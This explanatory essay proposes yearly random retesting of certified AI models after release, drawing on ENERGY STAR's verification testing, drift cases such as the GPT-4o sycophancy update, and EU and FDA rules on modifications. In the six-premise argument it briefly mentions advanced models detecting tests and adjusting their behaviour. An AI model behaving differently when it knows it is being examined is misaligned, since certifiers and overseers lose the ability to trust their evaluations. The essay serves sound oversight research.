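# Yearly random testing of released AI models as a check on changes made after certification

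## What it would mean to verify a certified AI model after release

In verification testing, a laboratory obtains another unit of a certified product after it has gone on the market and repeats the measurements made before launch. ENERGY STAR, the US government's label for energy-efficient products, has a programme of this kind, called "off-the-shelf" testing. The tester obtains the product the way an ordinary customer would, instead of having the maker supply it.

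*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) describes existing checks on AI as taking place almost entirely before release, although developers keep changing their products afterwards. The appliance method could address this by keeping a list of certified AI models, drawing a random sample from it each year, buying access as customers do, and testing whether each sampled model still behaves as it did when the certifier tested it.

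Certified behaviour is how a model behaved in the tests its certificate is based on, and deployed behaviour is how it behaves for customers at a given time. The scheme is useful to the extent that it reveals gaps between the two.

### How a model reaches a customer

A language model begins as a file of weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. To answer a request, a provider loads the weights onto chips and runs software that turns the customer's text into a reply. The provider also chooses a numerical precision, the number of bits used to store each weight. Using fewer bits (quantization) costs less and slightly alters the model. The provider usually adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the customer may never see. Filters check the request and the reply for forbidden content, and a router decides which machine, or sometimes which of several models, handles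 the request. Everything between the weights and the customer is the serving stack. The customer reaches it through an app such as ChatGPT or through an endpoint, an address at which one provider serves one model to paying users.

A change can enter at any of these points. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) notes that providers update the layers on separate schedules, often without changing the public name.

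The model behind a name may also change. A snapshot is a dated or numbered model that the provider means to keep fixed, while an alias is a name whose underlying model the provider can replace. OpenAI's alias "chat-latest" points to the model that ChatGPT's paying users currently get, and OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that the company moved the alias to a new model on August 6 and again on October 7. A certificate issued to "chat-latest" in July would describe the model from two replacements ago.

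Snapshots are safer, but they mainly fix the weights. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises fixed weights for each model ID but says that the router, the safety classifiers and the logic for choosing words can change, occasionally with minor effects on behaviour. Ristea and Mavroudis sent OpenAI's models the same request thousands of times over two months and logged the code that OpenAI attaches to each reply to identify the serving configuration. The steadiest snapshot returned 37 different codes, and its most common code appeared in under a fifth of replies. A customer therefore cannot treat the snapshot's name as a guarantee that nothing has changed, although a new code does not prove new behaviour.

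An outsider also cannot tell from documents whether a released model is still the one that was certified, so the remaining option is to test it. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine AI developers that sell access to their own models and found that none lets outsiders confirm that the model now answering requests is the one covered by the published safety evaluation.

### Drift and its causes

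Drift is a difference between certified and deployed behaviour that arises after certification, whatever its cause. The known cases fall into a few families.

A training update changes a model's weights. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT with a version that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that this was one of a series of updates under the same name, five of them major, and that the company's pre-launch evaluations had generally looked good. OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday, patched the system prompt on Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday, so "GPT-4o" referred to at least three different products within four days.

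Changing a system prompt or filter does not change the model's weights. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to its coding product, Claude Code, telling the model to be less wordy. Combined with other prompt changes, the instruction made the code worse, and Anthropic withdrew it four days later. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reported that neither the API endpoint nor the weights had changed, so customers who used the same models directly through the API noticed no difference.

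The system that serves a model can also develop faults or be changed to save money. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, Anthropic traced a spell of poor answers in August and September 2025 to infrastructure bugs. One bug sent requests to the wrong servers and, in its worst hour, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to InfoQ (2025). Changes made to save money are harder to document because most hosts don't disclose the numerical precision they use. Abraham and Bucknall found that one of seven hosting companies publishes it.

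The definition of drift includes improvements. On September 25, 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug that had degraded the way both models read images, and advised customers to rerun their evaluations. A certificate based on tests from those three days would probably have described a worse product than the one on sale a week later. Some changes to the stack may also cause little or no drift. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster without changing its weights, and mentions no effect on answers.

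### Two things that look like drift

Customers can get worse results from an unchanged model because they have started asking it for different things. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a catalogue of silent failures in measuring AI systems, classes this as "model drift", along with silent updates by the provider. The two are quite different for a certifier. Suppose a model errs on 2% of short questions and 10% of long ones. If long questions grow from a tenth of the traffic to half, the overall error rate rises from 2.8% to 6%, even though the model is the same. Retesting it on the original questions would correctly show no drift. The certification test may need new questions, but that is a fault in the standard rather than in the model.

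A model can also fail a later test because its certificate was wrong from the start. Suppose the standard requires a model to refuse at least 190 of 200 dangerous requests, or 95%, and Model A actually refuses 94% of such requests. On a fresh set of 200, it will pass by luck about one time in three. If it is certified this way, it has about a two in three chance of failing the next year's test, even though nobody has changed it. A failed test is therefore evidence that the model has changed only if the tester can compare the result with what the model did at certification. ENERGY STAR has separate procedures for products that fail later testing and for products certified in error, and an AI scheme would need the same separation.

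### Conformity and sameness

So there are two different checks a tester could run. A conformity check establishes whether the product still meets the standard. A sameness check establishes whether it is still the product that the certifier tested. A model can pass either one and fail the other. Take Model A again, and a Model B that began with a perfect score:

| | Refusals at certification (of 200) | Refusals a year later (of 200) | Conformity check (190 needed) | Sameness check |
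|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 190 | 188 | Fails | Passes |
| Model B | 200 | 191 | Passes | Fails |

A's loss of two refusals could easily be due to chance. B lost nine, and if B had not changed, a gap that wide would appear in fewer than one in two hundred comparisons. B has drifted but still deserves its label, at least on this measure.

Totals can also hide a change. A model might refuse 190 requests in both years and let through a different ten each time. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language-model systems safely, has a simple statistic for this, the share of requests whose outcome differs between two versions:

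D = Pr[ g₁(x) ≠ g₂(x) ]

Here x is a request drawn from a fixed test set, and g₁ and g₂ are the outcomes (answer, refuse, pass to a human) that the old and new versions produce. In the example where two groups of ten requests swap outcomes, D is 20 out of 200, or 10%, although the refusal rate is unchanged. *RADE* treats a value above zero as a reason to review the requests whose outcomes changed rather than as a failure, since the update may have improved them. D does not detect a change in a reply's content if the outcome stays the same.

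The proposal depends on the sameness check, because a conformity check catches drift only when it crosses a threshold on something the standard measures. For example, OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation that tracked sycophancy, so a conformity test built from the company's own evaluations might well have passed the April update behind GPT-4o's flattery. A comparison with saved replies to ordinary conversations would have been more likely to catch the change. The sameness check requires outputs or weights kept from certification as a reference. The conformity check is still needed afterwards to decide whether a model that has changed should lose its certificate.

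Deciding how strictly to define "the same" is harder, and researchers use different definitions. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) tests the null hypothesis that the model's parameters are identical at both dates. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) count two services as equivalent only if they give the same distribution of responses to every prompt. For image generators, *FARE* (2026) treats a product as uncertified after any undeclared change to the model or its processing steps.

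Being that strict penalises honest providers. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested services that were running the open model Qwen3.5-27B as claimed, some of them in settings that its documentation or common practice allows, such as with step-by-step reasoning switched off. When each service was compared with the default setting alone, the test wrongly flagged 69% of the honest services. When each was compared with every permitted setting, the figure fell to 1.4%. Loosening the tolerance did not help, because some permitted settings changed the model's behaviour more than swapping in cheaper or tampered weights did. A workable certificate therefore has to list the configurations it covers, and a released model has to count as the same if it matches any one of them.

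### The argument in six premises

Suppose that a certified model has drifted. A yearly random sample will reveal it if all of the following hold.

1. **The changed version is on the list.** The list from which the scheme draws is the sampling frame. If it holds public names, every GPT-4o update shares one line with the original.
2. **The draw picks it.** A sample leaves most of the list untested in any one year.
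3. **The tester gets what customers get.** Abraham and Bucknall point out that Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own endpoint lacks. A tester who buys from one learns little about that filter's effect on customers of the other.
4. **The test falls while the change is live.** Anthropic's instruction to be less wordy lasted four days.
5. **The test can tell the change from noise.** Language models give varying answers to the same question. When users complained about Claude Code in March 2026, Anthropic at first struggled to separate the complaints from normal variation, and its internal evaluations did not initially reproduce the problems.
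6. **The model behaves under test as it does in use.** Papakonstantinou and colleagues warn that advanced models can increasingly detect a test and adjust. Here the provider may have delivered the genuine product, and the product itself reacts to the signs of an examination.

The argument is valid, in that a scheme which satisfies all six does catch the change. Each premise holds only some of the time, however, and the detection probability, the chance that the scheme catches a given drifted version, is roughly the product of the six chances:

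P(detection) ≈ p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

Six chances of 90% each multiply to about 53%. If just one of them, such as the chance that a model is drawn for testing, falls to 10%, the product falls to about 6%, however good the laboratory is.

The formula is exact if each p is the probability that its premise holds given that all the earlier ones do. Estimating the six probabilities separately and multiplying their averages gives an approximation, because it assumes that the premises are independent. That assumption is sound for the draw, since a lottery is no more likely to pick a changed model than an unchanged one, but it can be badly wrong for the other premises.

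Large changes are easy to measure, but users notice them and providers reverse them quickly. Suppose half of all changes are glaring, last four days and are detected by any test, while the other half are subtle, last all year and are detected one time in ten. A yearly test would then catch under 6% of changes, because the glaring ones have nearly always been reversed by test day and the test misses most of the subtle ones. Multiplying the average chance that a change is live on test day (about 51%) by the average chance that a test can detect it (55%) gives 28%, which is too high because the changes that are easiest to detect are live for the shortest time.

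Multiplying the premises' probabilities can also give too low a figure, when a single cause breaks several premises together. If half of all providers recognise the tester's account, send it the certified version and warn the model that it is being tested, premises 3 and 6 each hold only for the other half. Multiplying their probabilities gives 25%, but both premises hold for the same providers, so the right figure is 50%.

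## How Energy Star tests products after they are sold, and what its compliance figure means

Certifiers working for ENERGY STAR have bought labelled products and retested them every year since 2011, which makes the programme the closest precedent for the proposal. It publishes a compliance rate, the share of tested products that met the standard, which people often quote as 95%. The rate can't be read as the chance that yearly testing catches a product that has got worse, because of how the certifiers choose, buy and judge the products.

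### From self-reported figures to yearly tests

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) created the Energy Star label in 1992 for computers and monitors, and the Department of Energy (DOE) joined four years later. The label now covers more than 70 product categories, according to *ENERGY STAR Program* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress. For its first 18 years, the programme relied mostly on manufacturers' own claims. A company signed a partnership agreement, entered its product's energy figures on a form and certified that they met the specification. Compact fluorescent bulbs needed results from an independent laboratory, but refrigerators did not.

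In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tested what such a system would let through. Its investigators created four companies consisting of websites, rented mailboxes and cell phones, and applied for the label for 20 imaginary products. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) reports that 15 of them got it. One was a gasoline-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. Another was a room air cleaner, shown on the company's website as a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached. A computer monitor won approval within 30 minutes. Officials rejected two products and had not responded on the other three when the investigation ended.

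Only four of the 20 products needed any outside verification, and the requirement helped only when officials checked that the evidence existed. They rejected a ventilating fan after contacting the testing organisation named on the form and learning that it had never tested the fan. They rejected a fluorescent bulb because no designated laboratory had certified it. They approved the air cleaner after asking whether it met a required safety standard and receiving an email saying that it did.

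GAO tested only the programme's certification process. Officials replied that they also tested products already on sale, but GAO did not examine that claim. Those tests were few, and EPA told GAO that it retested only high-volume products. According to Electricity Forum's *EPA, DOE take steps to strengthen ENERGY STAR*, EPA tested 20 televisions and 16 imaging products in 2009 and found that all of them complied. Even if 8% of such products did not comply, a sample of 36 would contain no failures about one time in twenty. Architect's *Energy Star Under Fire* mentions a recent audit of household appliances that found 98% compliance.

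Companies had exposed some faulty products by testing their competitors' models. In January 2010 the appliance maker Haier settled with DOE over four freezer models that, because of a defective part, may have used more energy than Haier had reported. Of the cases GAO mentions, this is the closest to a product changing after certification, although GAO does not say whether the defect was there from the start.

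DOE began a larger trial in 2010. It chose 239 models of refrigerators, freezers, clothes washers, dishwashers, room air conditioners and water heaters, and had five independent laboratories spot-check one unit of each. DOE (2012) reports that 44 models, or 18%, performed more than 5% worse than the specification. DOE then tried to test up to seven more units of each of those 44 models. Twelve turned out to comply, eight were not retested, in some cases because the model was no longer on sale, and DOE referred the other 24, or 10% of the models in the trial, to EPA. The 24 include 13 air conditioners in DOE's summary, but its detailed tables list only nine, which would lower the share referred to about 8%.

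At first, DOE told a manufacturer as soon as one of its models did poorly in a spot check. Manufacturers often responded by discontinuing the model before DOE could buy more units. DOE then began withholding the result until it had tested at least four units.

In January 2011 EPA began requiring independent certification. A certification body, an outside organisation that EPA recognises, now reviews a product's laboratory results before the product can carry the label, and each year it must retest a share of the products it has certified. ENERGY STAR has more than twenty of these bodies and over 500 recognised laboratories. Manufacturers pay for the retests. DOE kept its own government-funded programme, in which it tests products it suspects may not comply. Its grounds for choosing a model include a manufacturer's past failures, new technology and ratings far above the specification (DOE,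 2011).

DOE is taking over from EPA as the programme's lead agency under an agreement of March 3, 2026 (EPA, 2026). The two agencies issued a transition plan on August 28 that covers the trademark and the databases, and EPA's *ENERGY STAR* (2026) gives July 2027 as the completion date. The Congressional Research Service notes that EPA has not worked on updating product specifications since early 2025, and that some agreements with EPA alone will need changing. Utility Dive reported that both agencies have committed to adequate funding and staff, after the Trump administration had tried to cut the programme in its budget requests. The yearly testing requirement remains in force, and the latest published summary of results covers 2023.

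### How certifiers choose and buy the products

At the start of each calendar year, EPA sends certifiers a list of product models it wants tested. These nominations can fill up to half of a certifier's quota in each category, and the certifier must pick the rest at random from the products it has certified.

ENERGY STAR's *Verification Testing of Products* gives the minimum quota as 5% to 20% of unique models, depending on the category, but the lists for individual years have no category at 20%. For 2026, ENERGY STAR requires 10% for most household appliances, heating equipment and commercial kitchen equipment, and 5% for computers, servers, displays, televisions, windows and a few others. EPA's *2024 ENERGY STAR Verification Testing by Product Category* (2023) has the same two levels. At the minimum rate, a typical computer model would be tested once in twenty years, which is much longer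 than it stays on sale.

The products EPA nominates for testing are far from representative of the market. ENERGY STAR's *LED Lamps Original Equipment Manufacturer Performance Assessment* (2022) says that a light bulb is more likely to be nominated if its manufacturer has failed before or has little test history, or if many utilities offer rebates on it. The Congressional Research Service also lists high sales and requests to check a competitor's product as factors.

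When certifiers choose products to test, they also count a family of models certified on one test report as a single product, and do the same for a product that several brands sell under their own names. They test no more than one member of each group in a year. ENERGY STAR's *Verification Testing Roles and Responsibilities* requires certifiers to replace a model tested in the previous year with an alternate. A manufacturer whose product passes in 2026 therefore knows that no certifier will test it again before 2028. This is a drawback for detecting changes made after certification, because it gives the manufacturer a predictable period in which to make them.

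Once the list is final, the certifier tells the brand owners which models it has chosen, and may ask them where the products are on sale. It then buys from an online or physical shop if it can, and goes to the manufacturer only for products that no shop stocks. EPA's *Standard Operating Procedure for Certification and Verification of Products* (2025) requires the units to be sealed and packaged for the general market, except for built-to-order goods and a few other categories. The advance notice is tolerable because a manufacturer cannot easily alter a sealed refrigerator that is already in a shop's warehouse. But a company that runs an AI model on its own servers can change it between the notice and the test.

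If the chosen product is no longer available, the certifier replaces it with another from the same brand owner where possible. Manufacturers must keep certifiers informed about availability, and products that are no longer sold come off the list.

In some industries, a trade association runs the sampling. The appliance makers' association, AHAM, does this for products including clothes washers and dryers, and samples 10% of each participating company's basic models. A basic model is a group of products with essentially identical energy-related features.

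### How a product passes or fails

The laboratory, normally an independent one in North America, repeats the certification test using the same method and requirements. EPA's *ENERGY STAR Verification Testing for Certification Bodies* (2024) sets out two rules for judging products other than lighting. Which rule applies depends on how the product earned its label.

If the manufacturer qualified the product with a single test, the certifier tests one unit, which must meet the specification with no tolerance. A product close to the limit can fail because the tested unit happens to perform worse than most, so a prudent manufacturer leaves a margin.

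If the product qualified on the average of several units, as federal test methods require for many appliances, the certifier buys four units at once and tests one. A result that misses the specification by less than 5% counts as a pass, and the testing stops there. Otherwise the laboratory tests the other three. For a product with an upper limit L on its energy consumption, the model passes if

mean of the four results ≤ the smaller of L + 3.182 × s/√4 and 1.05 × L

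Here s is the standard deviation, which measures how much the four results vary, and dividing it by √4 gives the standard error, the likely error in their average. The multiplier 3.182 comes from Student's t distribution, which is commonly used for small samples. The manufacturer gets more leeway when the units vary a lot, because the average of four scattered results is a less reliable estimate of the model's true average. The second term caps that leeway at 5%. For products with a minimum efficiency, the same leeway applies below the minimum.

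Suppose a freezer model may use at most 400 kilowatt-hours a year. The first unit tested uses 424, which is 6% over the limit, and the other three use 405, 412 and 399. The mean is 410 and the standard deviation is about 10.7, which puts the threshold for the mean at about 417. The model therefore passes, even though three of its four units exceeded the limit.

A more consistent freezer, whose units use 421, 417, 419 and 418 kilowatt-hours, would fail. Its mean is 418.75, and because the results barely vary, the threshold is only about 403. But if the laboratory had first tested the unit that used 419, which is 4.75% over the limit, it would have stopped there and passed the model. A manufacturer whose freezer used 396 kilowatt-hours at certification could therefore let consumption rise by almost 6% and still have a fair chance of keeping the label.

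The pilot suggests why EPA tolerates this. Of the 36 models that went on past the spot check or straight to EPA, 12 turned out to comply, so failing models on the basis of one unit would have been wrong for about a third of them. The tolerance protects manufacturers from that kind of error, but it also lets small deteriorations go unnoticed.

When a product fails, the certifier must report it to EPA within two business days of the final report, before telling the brand owner. The brand owner then has 20 days to respond, and can dispute the result and later appeal. EPA's *Disqualification Procedures* (2018) let the agency take no action if the failure was due to an administrative error or the product missed the requirement by a trivial amount. Otherwise EPA disqualifies the model, and the company must stop shipping units that carry the label.

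The same procedures cover products that a company has modified after certification without changing the model number. The corrective measures then apply to every unit sold under that number, whichever version it is. EPA can act without first establishing when the product changed.

### Where the 94% comes from

The most recent compliance figure is 94%. EPA's *ENERGY STAR Labeled Products*, the summary for 2023, reports that certifiers completed tests on 1,218 models and EPA disqualified 74. Those 74 are 6.1% of the models tested, which leaves a compliance rate of 93.9%.

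In 2012, the overall compliance rate was 93%, and the rate for products in the heating and cooling industry's own programme was 97.2%, according to Contracting Business' *AHRI's EPA Energy Star Compliance Rate Reaches 97%* (2013). ENERGY STAR's *2015 Program Compliance CB Webinar* (2015) reported 2,070 products tested in 2014 and 58 unique disqualifications, which works out to a compliance rate of 97%.

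| Round of testing | Models tested | Disqualified or referred to EPA | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOE pilot, begun in 2010 | 239 | 24 | 90% |
| All categories, 2012 | not given | not given | 93% |
| All categories, 2014 | 2,070 | 58 | 97% |
| All categories, 2023 | 1,218 | 74 | 94% |

None of these figures is the familiar 95%. ENERGY STAR's archive lists a summary for every year from 2011 to 2022, so the 95% may come from a year missing from the table, or it may be a rounded version of several years' figures. Anyone who quotes it should name the year.

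The difference between 94% and 95% would be small in any case. If the 1,218 models were a purely random sample, the usual margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.94 × 0.06 / 1,218) ≈ 0.013

or 1.3 percentage points either way. The true compliance rate of all labelled products would then probably lie between about 92.6% and 95.3%.

The nominations make that reading unreliable, because half the sample may not have been chosen at random. Suppose nominated products made up half the sample, or 609 models, and 55 of them were disqualified, compared with 19 of the 609 that certifiers chose at random. The random half would then have a compliance rate of 97%, which would be the better estimate for the label as a whole. If the nominated products were no worse than the others, the estimate would stay at 94%. Both cases produce the same 74 disqualifications, and EPA's summary does not separate the two groups.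 Since past failures are one reason for a nomination, the 94% figure probably understates the label's compliance somewhat. A larger sample would not fix this, because the margin of error covers only the chance variation in random selection.

Other features of the scheme also raise the compliance rate. The 5% tolerance lets some products that narrowly miss the requirement pass, and EPA excuses some failures after review. A manufacturer that expects to fail can also avoid the test by taking the product off the market. In its 2015 webinar, ENERGY STAR told certifiers not to withdraw the certificate of a product chosen for testing without EPA's agreement, unless the product was no longer available. The pilot showed that manufacturers will discontinue a model after a bad spot check, but it is unknown how many do so merely because a certifier has chosen the model for testing.

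The compliance rate also depends on which categories certifiers test most. Building materials accounted for 477 of the 2,070 tests in 2014 and only three disqualifications. By 2023, the number of tests on them had fallen to 78. Without building materials, the 2014 rate would have been about half a percentage point lower, even with the same results for every other product.

The rate also doesn't measure the share of purchased products that comply, because it gives a bestselling refrigerator and an obscure one the same weight. The 58 unique disqualifications in 2014 covered 121 products when EPA included related versions. Some categories have samples too small to support any conclusion. In 2023, for example, certifiers tested only one television.

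### Most of the failures were lights

Lighting accounted for 45 of the 74 disqualifications in 2023, although it made up only 132 of the 1,218 tests. (EPA puts lighting and fans in one group of 213 tests. The counts below leave the fans with everything else.)

| Category, 2023 | Tests completed | Models disqualified | Disqualifications per 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| LED bulbs and other lamps | 21 | 18 | 86 |
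| Luminaires (light fittings) | 79 | 25 | 32 |
| Decorative light strings | 32 | 2 | 6 |
| Everything else | 1,086 | 29 | 3 |
| All products | 1,218 | 74 | 6 |

Products other than lighting thus had a compliance rate of about 97%, but the results varied by product type. EPA disqualified four commercial fryers and one computer in a year when certifiers ran eight tests on fryers and 77 on computers.

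The row for bulbs does not mean that 86% of them failed, because EPA cautions that a model disqualified in 2023 may have failed its test in an earlier year. Such delays are especially likely for bulbs. Laboratories measure them when new, after 3,000 hours and after 6,000 hours of use, which takes about nine months, and the dispute process adds more time. Certifiers completed tests on 481 LED bulbs in 2020, EPA halved the quota for 2021, and only 21 new tests finished in 2023. The 2023 disqualifications therefore probably included failures from the larger earlier rounds. At the 14% rate that LED bulbs averaged between 2015 and 2020, the 21 new tests would have produced about three disqualifications.

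This flaw affects the published rate for every category, because EPA divides a year's disqualifications by the same year's tests, and the products disqualified in a year may not be the ones tested that year. The 94% figure therefore only approximates the share of tested models that passed. The rate tends to be too low in a year when testing shrinks.

Bulbs had long been a problem. In 2013 EPA began publishing failure rates for the factories that made compact fluorescent bulbs. Many of these factories supplied several brands. Manufacturers with poor records, and the brands that bought from them, faced more tests and had to document better quality control. The disqualification rate for these bulbs fell by a third between 2013 and 2016, and four of the five worst manufacturers certified no compact fluorescent bulbs under the next specification. EPA credits the extra oversight, which is plausible,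 but EPA had no comparison group to show what would have happened without it.

EPA later applied the same method to LED bulbs. The bulbs' yearly disqualification rate rose from 15% in 2015 to 18% in 2017, then fell to 11% in 2020. Results varied widely between manufacturers. Of the 53 with at least five products tested, 14 had none disqualified, while the worst lost the label for six of nine. One manufacturer had a fifteenth of the tests but more than a sixth of the disqualifications over the whole period (37 of 211).

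A purely random draw would have taken longer to find that manufacturer and would have tested fewer of its products afterwards. Targeting is a sensible use of a limited budget if the aim is to remove bad products. But EPA can also lower the compliance rate by targeting more products that are likely to fail, even while the products on sale are improving.

The compliance rate can also rise without any manufacturer building a better product. EPA ended the specifications for lamps and luminaires, except recessed downlights, on December 31, 2024, because lighting had become so efficient. Without those two categories, the 2023 results would have shown 31 disqualifications in 1,118 tests, a compliance rate of 97%.

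### Compliance, drift and detection

The compliance rate comes from testing products against a limit, so it does not show whether they have changed. A freezer with a limit of 400 kilowatt-hours a year passes even if its consumption has risen from 340 to 395 since certification, while one that has averaged 425 from the start fails even though its consumption has not changed.

DOE's own testing comes closer to checking whether a product has changed, because DOE compares the new measurement with the performance the manufacturer declared. But EPA lets companies declare a less efficient figure than the laboratory measured, and a cautious declaration would hide a later decline in efficiency. A certifier that wanted to measure drift would do better to compare the retest with the original laboratory report, which it has already reviewed. The compliance rate is not based on any such comparison. It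 also relies on laboratory measurements, which are misleading for any product that saves energy only under test, as some televisions appear to have done during the official test clip.

The compliance rate is the share of tested products that meet the standard, so it also doesn't show how likely testing is to catch a product that has changed for the worse. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 certified products no longer meet the standard. A certifier who tests 100 at random will find about five of them, or a tenth, while one who tests 500 will find about 25, or half. Both will report a compliance rate of about 95%.

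A weak test raises the reported compliance rate. If the laboratory overlooks half of the bad products that reach it, the first certifier will find two or three failures instead of five and report about 97.5% compliance, while the detection probability drops from 10% to 5%. A high compliance rate alone therefore can't show whether the products are good or the test is weak. An estimate of the chance of catching a changed product should start from ENERGY STAR's yearly testing quota of 5% or 10%.

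## What counts as one model version

A random sample needs a list on which every item appears exactly once. A missing item can never be drawn, and one listed twice is twice as likely as the others to be tested. Such a list is fairly easy to make for refrigerators, because each model has a number and a unit's design stays fixed once it leaves the factory. ENERGY STAR mainly has to decide which near-identical models to count as one family. AI providers also publish lists of model names, but a single name can cover many different products, and providers add and retire names within months.

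### Counting one model

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives it two names, one with a date and one without, so a list with both names would include the same model twice.

Model names can also confuse customers. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer asked whether the alias "gpt-5-mini" would keep working after OpenAI shut down the dated snapshot, and if so, which model it would point to. OpenAI now lists both names with the same shutdown date, December 11, 2026. OpenAI's *Deprecations* also describes "gpt-5.2-chat-latest" as a snapshot, although "latest" suggests an alias.

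The number of versions grows with the number of sellers. Anthropic runs its models on four platforms: its own API and services on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Amazon and Google also run Claude models themselves and set their own retirement dates. GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, sells access through its coding assistant, Copilot. In spring 2026 GitHub listed seven places to use Copilot's models: its website, a command-line tool and five code editors. GitHub passes requests and replies through its own content filters, and customers can turn on another filter that checks for matches with public code.

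Many models also have an effort setting, which controls how much they reason before answering. If Opus 4.5 were on sale in all these places with three effort settings in each, the list would grow like this:

| What the list separates | Entries for Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Public name only | 1 |
| Seller's platform (six clouds and GitHub) | 7 |
| GitHub's seven apps as well | 13 |
| GitHub's public-code filter, on or off | 20 |
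| Three effort settings for each | 60 |

If each system prompt counted as a separate version, the number of versions would have no upper limit, since every business that builds a product on the API can write its own. Some customers have also trained private copies of a model further on their own data, which changes the weights.

If 50 certified models are listed by public name, a 10% sample requires five tests. Splitting each model into 60 entries would lengthen the list to 3,000, and a 10% sample would then require 300 tests.

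Providers' catalogues are a poor guide to which configurations the list should count as separate versions. OpenAI sold "gpt-5-pro" as a separate model with its own snapshot, but the replacement it recommends is a reasoning setting of another model, GPT-6.1 Sol. GitHub gave the fast mode of Claude Opus 4.6 its own entry and deducted ten times as much from a customer's allowance for it. GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of Opus 4.6 (fast)* (2026) set its removal for June 29, two months before the ordinary version was removed. Other changes of setting get no entry. In August 2026 GitHub (2026) announced a new default effort level for Copilot's code reviews, so customers who had not changed the default would get a different configuration under the same name.

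### Three possible definitions

A certifier can shorten the list by deciding which differences make a new version. It could require the same weights, the same weights and serving stack, or the same measured behaviour. These definitions give different answers in awkward cases:

| Change | Same weights | Same weights and serving stack | Same measured behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | Same version | New version | New only if test results differ |
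| Lower-precision copy | New, if read strictly | New version | New only if test results differ |
| Router starts sending some questions to a smaller model | No clear answer | New version | New only if test results differ |

Defining a version by its weights is simple and close to what providers mean by a snapshot. But under that definition, the system-prompt change that made Claude Code worse in April 2026 would not have created a new version. It is also debatable whether a lower-precision copy is a new version, since its stored numbers are different but the host will probably sell it under the original name.

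Routers are even harder to treat as one version, because the customer is buying the output of several models. Copilot's "Auto" option, for example, picks a model according to availability. Suppose a router chooses between a large model that answers 90% of questions correctly and a small one that answers 80% correctly, and that both receive equally hard questions. If 30% of questions go to the small model, 87% of answers are correct. Raising the small model's share to 60% lowers the figure to 84%, even though neither model's weights have changed.

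Including the serving stack in the definition catches all of these changes, but also many that don't matter. If each configuration code that Ristea and Mavroudis logged counted as a version, even the most stable OpenAI snapshot would have 37 versions in two months, and most of its certificates might be obsolete before a tester could use them. The certifier would also depend on providers to report every change.

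Defining a version by its measured behaviour comes closest to what customers care about, and harmless maintenance doesn't create a new version. But nobody can use this definition to draw up the list, because the certifier would have to test a product to find out whether it was a new entry. A model can also drift a long way in small steps without counting as a new version. Suppose two versions count as the same if their scores are within two points of each other. A model that scores 90 at certification, 88.5 after one update and 87 after the next has never moved more than two points at once, but it is now three points below its certified score. The tester therefore has to compare each update with the certification record rather than with the previous update.

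The most practical arrangement is one definition for the list and another for the test. Each entry on the list would be a named model from one seller, together with the settings, prompts and filters that the seller has declared. Opus 4.5 would then have up to seven entries instead of 60. The tester would use measured behaviour to decide whether the product behind an entry is still the certified one. A seller that wanted to go beyond its declared range would need a new entry and a new certificate.

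### How the law separates updates from new products

European and American law both use declarations of this kind. Under the EU's AI Act, a "high-risk" AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, must pass a conformity assessment before it goes on sale. This assessment checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. *Article 43* of the Act requires a new assessment "in the event of a substantial modification".

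*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) defines a modification as substantial if it was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes its intended purpose. Article 43 allows a system that keeps learning after release to change in ways the provider determined in advance and documented. For a new assessment, general EU guidance on product rules lets the maker reuse tests of anything the change did not affect.

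The definition is unclear about many ordinary updates. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the Act's introductory text, gives a change of operating system as an example of a change that may affect compliance, which, read literally, could cover routine maintenance. Schnurr suggests that guidelines should consider changes to the model, to system prompts that unlock new abilities, and to filters. In one of his examples, a vendor replaces the language model in a job-screening tool with a newer one, which significantly changes the tool's accuracy. Whether the vendor needs a new assessment depends largely on whether such a replacement was foreseen in the original assessment.

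A product's performance can also change without anyone altering the product. For example, a hospital uses one AI system to score patients' risk before surgery and another to watch for deterioration afterwards. The second system's alarm thresholds depend on the first system's scores. The maker of the scoring system recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, which is unlikely to count as a substantial modification. But the second system now receives different scores from those its maker tested it with, and may become less reliable.

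These rules are not yet in force for most high-risk systems. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, a May 2026 political agreement postponed the deadline for uses such as employment, education and law enforcement from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. The rules also don't apply to general-purpose chatbots unless someone uses one for a high-risk purpose. Such chatbots generally have no initial conformity assessment to compare a later version with, according to Schnurr, but a voluntary certificate would provide a baseline.

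In the United States, a medical device maker normally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has let the agency approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device, and changes that follow the plan need no new submission. In its guidance for AI-enabled devices, first finalized in December 2024, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

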